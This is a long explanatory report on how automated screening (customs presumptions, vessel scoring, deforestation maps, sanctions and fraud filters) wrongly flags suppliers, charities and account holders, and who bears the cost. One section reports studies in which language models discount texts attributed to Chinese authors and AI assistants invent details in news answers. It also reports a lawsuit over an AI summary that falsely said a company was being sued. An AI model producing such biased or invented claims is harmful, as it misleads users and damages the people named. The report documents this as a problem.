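The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA; U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-78*, 2021) requires U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to presume that certain goods are products of forced labour and that US law bars them. The rule covers goods "mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part" in Xinjiang and goods from companies on the government's Entity List. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning it holds until the affected party proves otherwise. The list held 187 names after an expansion in July 2026, and the Department of Homeland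 Security added three more in October. A listed company can ask to be removed.

CBP can make an exception only if the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the entry, has followed the government's guidance and answered every inquiry completely. CBP must also find "by clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour went into the goods. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the criminal standard of proof. Within 30 days of granting an exception, CBP must publish a report that names the goods and the evidence. Neither the smelter nor Tarvena can apply for an exception.

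An importer can also seek an applicability review, in which it argues that the presumption doesn't apply. The Ohio company would try to show that the metal in its housings came from somewhere other than Xinjiang. In an exception review, it would concede that the metal came from Xinjiang and try to prove that nobody was forced to make it. CBP's June 2026 guidance builds on the same distinction, McAllister and colleagues write. If CBP only suspects a link, it may detain or exclude the goods, and the importer can seek either review. If CBP has determined that a link exists, it excludes the goods, and the importer can export them, destroy them or protest.

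Tarvena's best hope is the applicability review, but the review requires records that other companies hold. McAllister and colleagues warn that affidavits, redacted records and incomplete information on lower-tier suppliers are unlikely to satisfy CBP. The trader may not want to reveal its sources to a customer who could then buy from them directly. If it keeps ingots from several smelters in one warehouse, it may not know which smelter's ingots it sent to Izmir.

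### The argument for presuming

The argument starts from the claim that abuse in Xinjiang is widespread and organised by the state. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, cites Chinese government reports of more than 3 million labour transfers in 2023. A transfer is not proof of forced labour, and one person may be transferred more than once. CSIS argues that the programmes operate amid detention and surveillance, which makes it hard to imagine that people can freely refuse. If so, P(C | A) is high, and a flag on the whole region is wrong less often than it would be elsewhere.

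The next premise is that inspections cannot distinguish factories that use coerced workers from those that don't. According to CSIS, state coercion makes free interviews with Uyghurs in the region impossible. Suppose half the factories in a district use coerced workers, and 95 percent of factories pass an audit whether they do or not, because workers are afraid to complain. A factory that passes still has a one-half chance of using coerced workers, so the audit has provided no information. Members of Congress from both parties made the same point in a September 2026 letter, writing that the lack of trustworthy auditing "affirms the necessity" of the presumption (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026).

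Supporters conclude from this that the importer must provide the proof. Customs officers cannot investigate in Xinjiang, so a rule requiring them to prove forced labour in each shipment would stop almost no goods. The importer chooses its suppliers, can demand records from them and can buy elsewhere if they refuse.

CSIS offers some evidence that companies respond to the law. It cites BBC tests that found Chinese tomatoes in tomato paste labelled as Italian and sold in Britain and the EU, but in none of the packages tested from US shops. Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent. The law was probably not the only cause, since CSIS also credits American subsidies for drawing solar production elsewhere. Some companies have split their supply chains, keeping one free of Xinjiang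 inputs for American customers.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. If no auditor can get reliable evidence from inside Xinjiang, an importer can't either, so the presumption can hardly be rebutted in practice for goods that really come from there. The law firm Allen & Overy warned early on, in *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Increases Pressure on U.S. Businesses* (2022), that the rule "may effectively amount to a complete import ban". Many supporters would accept that description. CSIS reports that hundreds of civil society groups regard full exclusion as the only fitting response to state-imposed labour.

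The argument is stronger for goods with only a suspected link, like the pump housings. Invoices, furnace logs and shipping papers from outside Xinjiang exist, and an importer can sometimes get them. For these goods, the burden of proof does separate some clean goods from tainted ones, but it also favors importers with cooperative suppliers and good lawyers.

### Objections to the presumption

Chinese officials and industry groups reject the first premise. CNA's *China's Commerce Ministry denies US accusation of forced labour in Xinjiang* (2026) reports the government's position that Xinjiang is free of forced labour. The China Cotton Association objected to a "presumption of guilt" and said that machines now do more than 90 percent of Xinjiang's cotton harvesting, according to the state-run Global Times (*China Cotton Association slams US inclusion of 43 Chinese companies*, 2026). If that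 figure is right, it weakens the claim that forced labourers pick the cotton, but it has less bearing on spinning mills, smelters and the factories that receive transferred workers. Outsiders cannot check the association's further claim that all employment is voluntary.

American trade lawyers object to the procedure. Under the older system, CBP needs reasonable suspicion about a particular producer or region before it can order goods withheld. Harris Sliwoski's *The UFLPA, the Question of Legislative Intent, and Its Impact on SMEs* points out that the newer act removed the need for CBP to investigate before detaining goods. The firm describes a long-running debate in the trade over whether the law is meant to catch forced labour or to reduce trade with China. Whatever the motive, a suspected link is enough to stop a Tarvena shipment, and only paperwork will free it.

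Another objection is that companies can re-export stopped goods. CSIS reports that 45 percent of companies with a stopped shipment had done so, according to a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG. Re-exporting leaves a wrong flag uncorrected and, when the flag is right, sends the tainted goods to consumers in another country.

Importers who avoid Xinjiang products also risk penalties in China. In February 2025 the Chinese commerce ministry put PVH, an American clothing group, on its Unreliable Entity List after an inquiry into alleged discrimination over Xinjiang products. *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict between the two countries' laws, in which a purchasing policy that names the region may help a company in an American customs review but count against it in Beijing. An importer subject to both has a reason to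 drop suppliers without explanation.

### How many shipments CBP has stopped

CBP publishes its results on a dashboard. Mondaq's *New Sectors Designated as High Priority Enforcement Under UFLPA* took figures from it in 2025, and Santos and colleagues compared CBP's old and new counting methods in early 2026. US fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025.

| Period | Counting method | Stopped | Outcome | Reported by |
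|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022–2024 | Old | 10,142 | 5,353 released (53%) | Mondaq |
| Fiscal 2025, part of the year | Old | 6,613 | 430 released (6.5%) | Mondaq |
| Fiscal 2025 | Old | 7,423 | 6,156 denied (83%) | Santos and colleagues |
| Fiscal 2025 | New | 22,398 | 10,225 denied (46%) | Santos and colleagues |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | New | 17,651 | 10,959 denied (62%) | McAllister and colleagues |

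The last two rows are inconsistent, since the longer period has the smaller total. LaScaleia (2026), in *Plenty of Downside for Investors from a Trade Tool Trump Hasn’t Used*, counts 11,382 shipments for fiscal 2025 and 5,650 for part of fiscal 2026. These figures roughly agree with those of McAllister and colleagues, but not with those of Santos and colleagues. Revisions may explain part of the difference. In a letter to the government, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, cited a press report that CBP's website showed 14 stopped shipments for July 2025 until a reporter asked about it, and 184 afterwards.

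All the sources agree that the value of stopped goods fell sharply. LaScaleia reports a drop from $1.76 billion in fiscal 2024 to $167 million in fiscal 2025, though the number of shipments barely changed. He attributes the drop to the Trump administration's wish for stable trade relations with China, while DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi cite reports that tariff work drew staff away. Neither explanation involves a change in the amount of forced labour.

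The earlier peak came mainly from solar panels. Groom (2026) reported for Reuters that the customs category containing solar panels and cells made up 82 percent of the $3.94 billion in goods stopped since 2022, and that most of the solar shipments came from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Most of the stopped goods, by value, were therefore flagged because of an ingredient and came from countries other than China.

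### Why the release rate is not a false-positive rate

The 53 percent release rate doesn't establish what share of flags were wrong, nor does the later 6.5 percent rate establish that CBP's targeting improved. Mirza (2026), in *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy*, comes close to treating the release rate as an error rate when he writes that, at a rate of about 50 percent, shipments had a fairly significant chance of being "eventually deemed free of forced labor".

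In a hypothetical example, CBP stops 100 shipments and releases 25 in each of two years. In the first year, 60 of the shipments are clean, but only 20 of their importers send in full records and the other 40 give up. CBP also releases 5 of the 40 tainted shipments because of misleading papers. In the second year, only 10 shipments are clean, and CBP releases all of them along with 15 tainted ones. The release rate is 25 percent in both years, but 60 percent of the flags are wrong in the first year and 10 percent in the second.

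Some importers give up on getting their goods admitted. KPMG's finding on re-exports is one sign of this, and Santos and colleagues suggest that some importers exported or abandoned goods in fiscal 2025 because an admissibility review was a heavy burden for a low-value shipment. The average value that year, calculated by the new method, was $8,547. It would make no financial sense for a company to spend $20,000 tracing cotton to free a consignment worth less than half that, even if it were certain that the cotton came from Texas.

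CBP's dashboard also does not distinguish between two kinds of release, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). In a successful applicability review, CBP accepts that the goods had no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, which does not establish that workers elsewhere in the supply chain were free. In a successful exception review, the link was real but the inference from it was wrong, and this is the error that matters most for judging an association flag. The law requires a public report only for exceptions. According to the trade publication Just Style, the act's lead sponsors complained that CBP did not think it had to report applicability reviews.

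U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) also announced in January, in its *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026), that it would count individual import transactions and stop updating the old series. A consignment with a shirt, a dress and a pair of trousers used to count as one shipment and now counts as three. According to Santos and colleagues, "stopped" now covers any shipment that CBP's systems halt as a potential violation, including some that nobody examines and whose importers never hear of the stop. For the same goods in the same year, the change cut the denial rate from 83 to 46 percent.

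Part-year figures also understate the release rate, because pending cases count as stopped but not as released. The rate also depends on whether it is measured by value or by number of shipments. Groom found that more than 79 percent of the stopped solar and semiconductor goods, by value, had eventually been released, while only about 35 percent of all shipments stopped up to August 2025, by number, had been.

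To measure the error rate properly, CBP would have to fully investigate a random sample of stopped shipments, including those whose importers gave up. To learn what the flags miss, it would also have to examine a random sample of unflagged shipments.

### Scoring fishing vessels from their tracks

Researchers have tried to detect forced labour remotely. The best-known attempt is *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor in the world's fishing fleet*, which Gavin McDonald and colleagues published in PNAS in December 2020. Large ships broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and satellites pick up the signals. The researchers matched the resulting tracks to vessels publicly reported for forced labour, and asked human rights practitioners what to look for. The reported vessels tended to travel farther from port, make fewer and longer voyages and fish for more hours a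 day.

A machine-learning model then scored about 16,000 longliners, squid jiggers and trawlers by how closely they resembled the reported vessels. It classed 14 to 26 percent of them, roughly 2,200 to 4,200 ships, as high-risk. Between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on those ships.

The model learned from a small group of known offenders and a large group of vessels whose status was unknown, some of which were presumably offenders too. It had no confirmed clean vessels to learn from. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning. The model recognised about 92 percent of the reported vessels, which is a measure of recall. Its precision was unknown, because nobody had boarded the thousands of other high-risk ships to check the crews' conditions. A ship may stay at sea for a year because its owner is holding the crew captive or because it is fishing for squid far from land.

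Wilf Swartz and colleagues argued in a 2021 letter to the journal that this "AIS-based profiling" fell short as a proof of concept. (AIS is the ships' radio system.) McDonald and colleagues defended the approach in a published reply.

*Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries* (2023), by Rocío Joo, McDonald and others, addressed part of the problem by testing a later model on vessels with certificates of decent working conditions. The model correctly cleared 98 percent of these and recognised 89 percent of the reported offenders. Its upper estimate was that about 28 percent of vessels might use forced labour. The 98 percent is useful evidence, but owners who seek a certificate may run unusual ships, and the model may be more likely to wrongly flag an honest owner without one. Joo and colleagues propose using the scores to guide port inspections,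 which can reveal that a flag was wrong, but a seafood buyer who drops a ship from a supplier list because of its score will not find this out.

### Cocoa farms that look like forest

Deforestation checks can flag a farm because it falls within a map square marked as deforested. The EU deforestation regulation bars cocoa, coffee and several other commodities if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Importers must supply the coordinates of the plots, and many check them against satellite maps. An amendment adopted in December 2025 set the regulation's start date as 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most micro and small ones.

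The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover of more than 10 percent, excluding land mainly under agricultural use. Many smallholders grow cocoa or coffee beneath taller shade trees, a practice called agroforestry. A one-hectare farm with 12-metre shade trees and 35 percent canopy cover meets all the physical criteria for forest and is excluded only because of its agricultural use, which is much harder to detect by satellite than tree crowns.

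Suppose a map classifies such a farm as forest in 2020, and the farmer cuts down old cocoa trees in 2023 to replant. The software detects forest in the earlier image and bare ground in the later one, and flags deforestation. The replanting is not deforestation under the legal definition, because the plot was already a farm.

An invented example shows how false flags can outnumber correct ones. A cooperative has 1,000 plots, 20 of which its members cleared from forest after the cut-off date, and the software catches 18. The map also mistakes 200 shaded farms for forest. Farmers have since replanted half of these, so the software wrongly flags 100 farms whose owners kept trees on their land. Only 18 of its 118 flags are correct, a precision of about 15 percent.

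The European Commission's research centre publishes a map of forest cover in 2020. The map isn't legally binding, and it can be wrong about a farm. Land records, older photographs or a visit can show that the farm's owner is right, but the buyer decides whether to consider this evidence and may have tens of thousands of plots to clear.

The regulation also rates countries by risk. In May 2025 the Commission rated Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high-risk. National authorities must check 9 percent of the companies that deal in goods from high-risk countries, 3 percent for standard-risk countries and 1 percent for low-risk ones. The rating only affects how often companies are checked, and a compliant exporter in a high-risk country can still sell.

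### When language models read the news

News reports are the loosest association, since they may be wrong, out of date or about somebody else. A language model that reads them can add mistakes. The most relevant published tests are of related tasks, and they suggest two dangers for a supplier.

One risk of using a language model to summarize news reports is that its judgment can shift with nationality. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on 24 topics, and varied the stated author. With no author given, the models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a person from China, agreement with the texts fell sharply, including in the model from the Chinese company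 DeepSeek. The models were rating arguments, not suppliers, but a model that discounts a text because its author is Chinese may also discount a Chinese factory's denial in a news story, and the analyst who reads the summary won't see that.

The model can also get the allegation itself wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major accuracy errors, including invented details, in 20 percent. These percentages are not an estimate of a vendor's error rate, because a screening tool that receives the full text of an article should do better than an assistant that has to find its own sources, and newer models are probably more accurate still.

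Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that the search engine's AI summaries had contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River said customers had cancelled contracts as a result.

A client could easily test its own tool for both problems. To look for national bias, it can run the same article through the tool several times, changing only the country and the names, and compare the grades. To look for invented allegations, it can require the tool to quote the sentence behind each allegation, then check that the sentence exists and concerns the right company. Neither check shows whether the newspaper had its facts right, so a mistaken report copied by ten websites could still produce ten accurate quotations.

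### Europe's list of risky places and products

The EU's ban on goods made with forced labour, which takes effect on 14 December 2027, relies less on association than the American ban. The Forced Labour Regulation of 2024 contains no presumption like the American one, so an authority generally has to establish forced labour itself before banning a product, although it can decide on the available facts if a company refuses to cooperate.

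The regulation requires the European Commission to set up a public database of forced-labour risks in particular places and products by 14 June 2026. The database must use independent and verifiable information, such as reports from the International Labour Organization, and must identify sectors and areas where a state imposes forced labour. It may not directly name companies.

That rule protects a company from public accusation but leaves it without an entry of its own to dispute. The regulation gives producers no procedure for challenging the entry for their region or product. A company whose goods are banned can ask the authority to review the decision based on new information, and can go to court. But a foundry whose region appears in the database, and whose customers then buy elsewhere, has no decision to submit for review.

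## Harm from wrong flags and who bears it

A wrong flag does not harm the target until a client acts on it. If an analyst at the Ohio company's bank compares two addresses, sees that Tarvena is not Tarvina and releases the payment that afternoon, the bank loses a few minutes' wages and the foundry loses nothing. The total harm to targets is therefore the number of wrong flags times the share that clients act on times the average loss when they do. The bank with a million customers wrongly flagged about 5,000 of them. If its analysts clear 98 percent of those alerts, 100 people are left with a problem, which might be anything from a late transfer to a lost home.

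Researchers know something about how many flags are wrong, a little about the resulting losses, and almost nothing about the share of wrong flags that clients act on.

| Harm | Who bears it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Payer and payee | Surveys of charities |
| Frozen money | Account holder or payee | One large regulatory case, individual lawsuits |
| Closed account | Customer | Polls and complaint counts, both self-reported |
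| Lost contract | Supplier | Very little, since suppliers rarely learn the reason |
| Detained goods | Importer, then supplier | Number and value of shipments, but not the losses |
| Damaged reputation | Person or organisation named | Individual legal cases |
| Lost work | Workers and their families | Studies of mining areas in Congo |

### Late transfers and frozen accounts

Charities that work abroad are useful for studying delays because they regularly send money to places banks consider risky. For *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), the Charity & Security Network, an association of American nonprofits, commissioned interviews with a random sample of 305 such charities. Two-thirds had had trouble with banks. Late wire transfers were the most common problem, at 37 percent, and 6 percent had lost an account. About 42 percent reported carrying cash when they could not send money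 through a bank, which is more dangerous for their staff and makes the money harder for governments to trace.

The survey recorded the charities' problems but not their causes, so it can't distinguish wrong flags from slow paperwork. Late transfers were about six times as common as account closures, so counting only closed accounts would miss most of the problems.

The best-documented case of automated freezing comes from fraud control, not sanctions screening. In 2020 Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 American states. When reports of unauthorised withdrawals surged that summer, the bank stopped investigating many of them and ran them through a filter with three indicators instead. If a report met any indicator, the bank automatically rejected it and, for most of the time it used the filter, froze the card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB),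 the US agency that protects bank customers, found that the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports in a little over eight months. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), some people went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

The bank had a fair idea of what would happen. In an internal presentation from September 2020, it noted that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". In California the bank sent cardholders to the state's benefits agency to prove who they were, although that agency had resolved only 1 percent of its calls in August. Until March 2021, cardholders could get around this only if a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press brought their complaint to the bank's executives.

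These cardholders were the bank's own customers, and federal law entitled them to an investigation of reported errors. Tarvena has no such right at the Ohio company's bank. But even customers can wait a long time for a resolution. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, who says Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 in it and has kept the money frozen for 18 months. He is suing, and the freeze may turn out to be justified.

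### Closed accounts

*Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud 2023) reports results from a 2022 poll by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims. In the poll, 27 percent of Muslims had ever had banking difficulties such as a refused application, a closed account or a payment under investigation, compared with 12 percent of the general public and 14 percent of Jewish respondents. Among Muslims who had had trouble with a personal account, a third had had one suspended or closed, about the same share as in the general public. This implies that about 8 percent of all Muslims polled had had a personal account suspended or closed at some point.

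Two of the follow-up answers suggest that software was involved. Of the Muslims who had trouble, 24 percent said the bank told them that a key word in a transaction was a red flag, compared with 4 percent of the general public. Of those who had trouble with a personal account, 29 percent said the bank had investigated the account over payments to others, compared with 14 percent of the general public.

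Other poll results fit less well with the idea that Arabic names cause the trouble. Muslims born abroad reported much less trouble (12 percent) than those born in the United States (35 percent), and white Muslims reported far more (42 percent) than Arab Muslims (14 percent). If name matching caused most of the trouble, one would expect roughly the opposite. Chouhoud suggests that American-born Muslims may do more of the things that lead to trouble, or may be quicker to notice unusual treatment by a bank. He also thinks that part of the overall gap may come from international transfers, which attract scrutiny whoever sends them. Although the poll is good evidence that Muslims report more trouble, it is weak evidence of how much of that trouble began with a wrong flag.

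A British survey has the same limit. Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* describes a report by the Muslim Charities Forum, an umbrella body. Of the charities surveyed, 68 percent had had difficulty opening an account, and more than four in ten had had banking services withdrawn.

Complaints to regulators are more current but harder to interpret. In *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, Berry (2026) reported in June that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 American consumers in recent months, alongside a chart of CFPB complaint data. The experts she cites think banks are reacting to the Trump administration's immigration policy, so many of these closures may be unrelated to sanctions lists or risk scores.

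The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before, and blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers, according to Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026). A rising count may therefore partly reflect more complaining rather than more harm. The CFPB also plans to stop publishing complainants' written accounts, which it considers one-sided, according to Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026). Without those accounts, outsiders will have difficulty telling an account closure caused by mistaken identity from a dispute over an overdraft.

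### The mosque in the database

In July 2014 HSBC wrote to the Finsbury Park Mosque in north London that it would close the mosque's account because it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". The letter gave no fuller reason. The following year, journalists with access to World-Check, a database then owned by Thomson Reuters that banks use to look up risky customers, found the mosque listed under terrorism.

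The entry had a basis in the past. The preacher Abu Hamza, whom an American court later convicted of terrorism offences, used the mosque as his base until police raided it in 2003. New trustees took over in 2005 and worked with the police and the local council. By 2014 the label was about nine years out of date, but a bank clerk who saw only the heading would not have known.

The mosque sued for libel. In February 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised in open court, accepted that the suggestion of continuing links to terrorism was false, and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. HSBC did not publicly connect its decision to close the mosque's account with the entry, so the case does not prove that the false entry led to the closure. The £10,000 was a negotiated sum and is a poor measure of the harm the label did to the mosque. Nobody outside World-Check knows how many banks looked the mosque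 up, or what they did next.

### Lost orders and detained cargo

A lost order, like Tarvena's, is probably the most common serious harm to a supplier, and nobody seems to have measured it. Buyers rarely give a reason, but Wolf River Electric, the solar installer suing Google, says its customers told it why they cancelled. Vendors could learn a lot about these losses if they wanted to, because they know when they corrected a wrong record, and a client's purchasing data would show whether orders fell while the mistake stood and recovered afterwards.

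Customs figures are much fuller, but they measure the value of the goods stopped rather than the resulting losses. The $3.94 billion in goods stopped under the Xinjiang law includes many that CBP later released. Suppose CBP detains $100,000 of winter coats in November and releases them in February. The importer has paid for storage and now sells the coats for $60,000, so it has lost at least $40,000 on a shipment that the statistics list as released. Who bears the loss depends on the contract. A large retailer can often make the factory take back goods that miss the season, but a small importer usually can't.

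### When buyers leave: eastern Congo

The strongest evidence about workers comes from a case that involved no automated scoring. A section of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 requires companies on American stock exchanges to report whether their products contain tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Armed groups in eastern Congo were taxing and looting the mines. Companies could still legally buy there, but they had to find out which mine their metal came from, in a war zone, and it was cheaper to buy elsewhere. Many buyers did so from the spring of 2011, and small-scale miners lost their market whether or not an armed group had come near them.

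A purchasing manager who sees a regional risk score faces the same choice. A rule or a customer holds her responsible for any link to a place, checking a particular supplier is expensive, and if she leaves, the harm falls on people she will never meet. It took an Act of Congress to make buyers leave Congo, but a scoring product can have the same effect on any district or industry its vendor chooses to grade.

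*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) uses household survey data on births to compare villages near the affected mines with other villages, before and after the law. Its most conservative estimate is that infant mortality near the mines rose by 143 percent, from about 60 to 146 deaths per 1,000 births. Mothers there also used less infant health care, which fits a fall in income.

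The law also increased the violence it was meant to reduce. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that looting of civilians increased and that militias' battles moved towards gold-mining areas, which the measures had barely affected. Armed groups that could no longer tax a working mine robbed people instead. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, followed events through 2015 and found that the effects had lasted. In a territory with an average number of affected mines, battles became 44 percent more common, looting 51 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent.

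These studies can't completely separate the effects of the American law from those of the Congolese government's suspension of mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The Enough Project, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left about two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyed. This can be true alongside the studies' findings, since a militia can leave a mine without leaving the area. Some mines found buyers again once tagging schemes could certify individual sites. Screening data good enough to clear a particular mine would have spared its workers much of the loss.

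### Why clients flag at tiny probabilities

A client that only wants to keep its own costs down will flag many targets that are almost certainly innocent. Let *p* be the probability that a target has the suspected property, given its score. Let C_fp be what a false positive costs the client, and C_fn what a false negative costs it. If the client flags the target, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it does not, its expected cost is p × C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when

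p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a missed sanctions case brings a bank a $1 million penalty and a false alert costs it $50 of an analyst's time. The bank then saves money on average by flagging any payee whose chance of being the listed party is above 50 / 1,000,050, or about 1 in 20,000 (0.005 percent). Now suppose each wrong flag also costs the payee $20,000, say because a foundry loses an order while its money is frozen. Counting that loss raises the threshold to 20,050 / 1,020,050, or about 2 percent. The bank's own threshold is nearly 400 times lower because the bank doesn't pay the foundry's $20,000.

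| Costs that count | False positive | False negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | $50 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Also the target's loss, in 1 wrong flag out of 100 | $250 | $1 million | 0.025% |
| Also the target's loss, in every wrong flag | $20,050 | $1 million | 2% |
| The target's loss, and a $10 million harm to victims | $20,050 | $10 million | 0.2% |

The second row is more realistic for a bank with careful analysts. If they clear 99 of every 100 wrong flags before anybody loses money, the average loss to a target is only $200, so a low threshold is easy to defend.

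Checking a customer can cost more than the customer's business is worth. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a small charity's account, and a thorough check of the charity's partners abroad would cost $500. The bank puts the chance of a serious problem at one in 1,000, and the penalty would be $1 million, so keeping the account unchecked has an expected cost of $1,000. Closing the account costs $300 in lost income, so on a one-year view the bank closes it, although the charity is 99.9 percent likely to be innocent. If the bank expected to keep the charity for two years, the account would bring in $600 and the check would be worth making. Refusing or dropping lawful business to avoid any chance of a penalty is called overcompliance, or de-risking among banks.

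The same calculation puts small suppliers at a disadvantage. The Ohio company has three other foundries to choose from, so it would lose almost nothing by dropping Tarvena, and almost any doubt is enough reason to do so.

### The cost of a missed case

So far the sums have treated the penalty as the whole cost of a miss, which understates the case for strict screening. A fine only moves money from a bank to the government. The harm comes from what the missed transaction paid for, perhaps a weapon or another year of captivity for a fishing boat's crew. In the last row of the table, a miss does $10 million of harm to its victims. Even counting the target's $20,000 loss in full, it is right to flag anyone with more than a one in 500 chance of being guilty. At that threshold, up to 499 innocent targets may lose $20,000 each for every real case, which in total is still slightly less than the victims'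 loss. A reader who thinks $10 million understates the harm of a life in forced labour will want an even lower threshold.

The conclusion depends on the flag preventing the harm. If a sanctioned buyer turned away by one bank finds another nine times out of ten, a correct flag prevents only $1 million of harm on average, and the threshold goes back up to 2 percent. In the Congo studies, the victims of careless avoidance included infants. Serious harm can therefore fall on either side of the formula, and a target may lose more than $20,000.

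### The 2026 penalties

Clients have good reason to fear missing a real risk. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, fined Merrill Lynch $7.5 million over a score threshold. Merrill, a subsidiary of Bank of America, used its parent's system, which bundled alerts about suspicious activity and gave each bundle a risk score. Investigators looked only at bundles that scored 20 or more. Alerts in lower-scoring bundles expired unreviewed after 13 months.

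The bank and Merrill regularly sampled bundles below the threshold of 20 to check how many would have led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks and brokers use to report questionable transactions to the government. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), some kinds of bundle below the threshold were estimated to lead to reports more often than some kinds above it. The firms knew this by April 2020 but kept the threshold until December 2023. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

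Their remedy was to lower the threshold and review old bundles. But if some low-scoring bundles yielded more reports than high-scoring ones, the score ranked them badly, and a better score might have led to more reports without more flags. The yield also measures only suspicion, since a filed report does not prove a crime. The SEC's case did not consider wrongly flagged customers.

The much larger penalty came on 13 October, when the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, the third-largest in its history. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set the main penalty at $1.2 billion, which includes $750 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks (Wiseman and Amiri, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026). The bank had failed to report more than $5 billion in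 suspicious transactions on time, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026), a reprint of Treasury's announcement. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits wilful violations between 2018 and 2025. In this area of law "wilful" includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean the bank intended to help launderers.

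Sanctions made up less than 1 percent of the total. OFAC settled 475 apparent violations, worth about $14.8 million, for $11.66 million, or about $24,600 per violation. That is far below the $1 million in the worked example. If a miss cost $24,600 and a false alert cost $50, the bank's threshold would be about 0.2 percent. The true cost of a miss is higher, because the bank also had to pay lawyers and search its old records.

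Several of the 475 violations began with someone dismissing a real match as a false positive. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a compliance blog's summary of the settlement, lists the causes. Analysts wrongly cleared some alerts on payments through blocked banks. A suppression rule automatically released others because they matched alerts an analyst had dismissed. The customer screening system ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when the name and date of birth exactly matched those of a blocked person, and three people with such matches made 31 transactions. When the bank rescreened all its customers in 2023, it got more alerts than it could handle, and a blocked business kept its account for 14 months.

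That last failure is an argument for precision, since so many wrong flags helped to hide a correct one. The suppression rule is a harder case, because such a rule also stops Tarvena's payments from setting off the same alert every month after an analyst has cleared the name. If banks respond to the settlement by scrapping these rules instead of reviewing them after each new listing, analysts will have to clear innocent namesakes repeatedly. The fine has put compliance officers on alert about how they oversee their monitoring software, according to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*.

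Regulators have also punished firms for ignoring negative news. In August FinCEN fined a broker-dealer $125 million, a record for such a firm. According to the law firm Troutman, hundreds of suspicious activity reports were late in part because the firm failed to act on negative news reports about high-risk customers. A bank that knows about this fine will be slow to dismiss even a doubtful article about a customer.

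### Penalties for turning people away

Wrongful refusals can cost clients money too. The CFPB's 2022 order made Bank of America refund the claims it had wrongly rejected and compensate cardholders for harm from frozen cards, with more for anyone who could prove a larger loss. The bank was fined $225 million, and the agency expected redress to reach hundreds of millions, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*. The fines work out at about $1,200 per wrongly rejected report, although they also covered other failings, such as telephone queues of an hour or more. Adding $1,200 to the $50 cost of a false alert in the worked example would raise the client's threshold from 0.005 percent to about 0.12 percent.

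US regulators and prosecutors put more pressure on banks over closed accounts in 2026. The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and reported that the nine largest national banks had policies that may have restricted services because of customers' political or religious views or lawful business, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) reports that the CFPB then began to act against the banks. Federal prosecutors have reportedly subpoenaed banks for the names of people whose accounts they closed and the reasons for the closures, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

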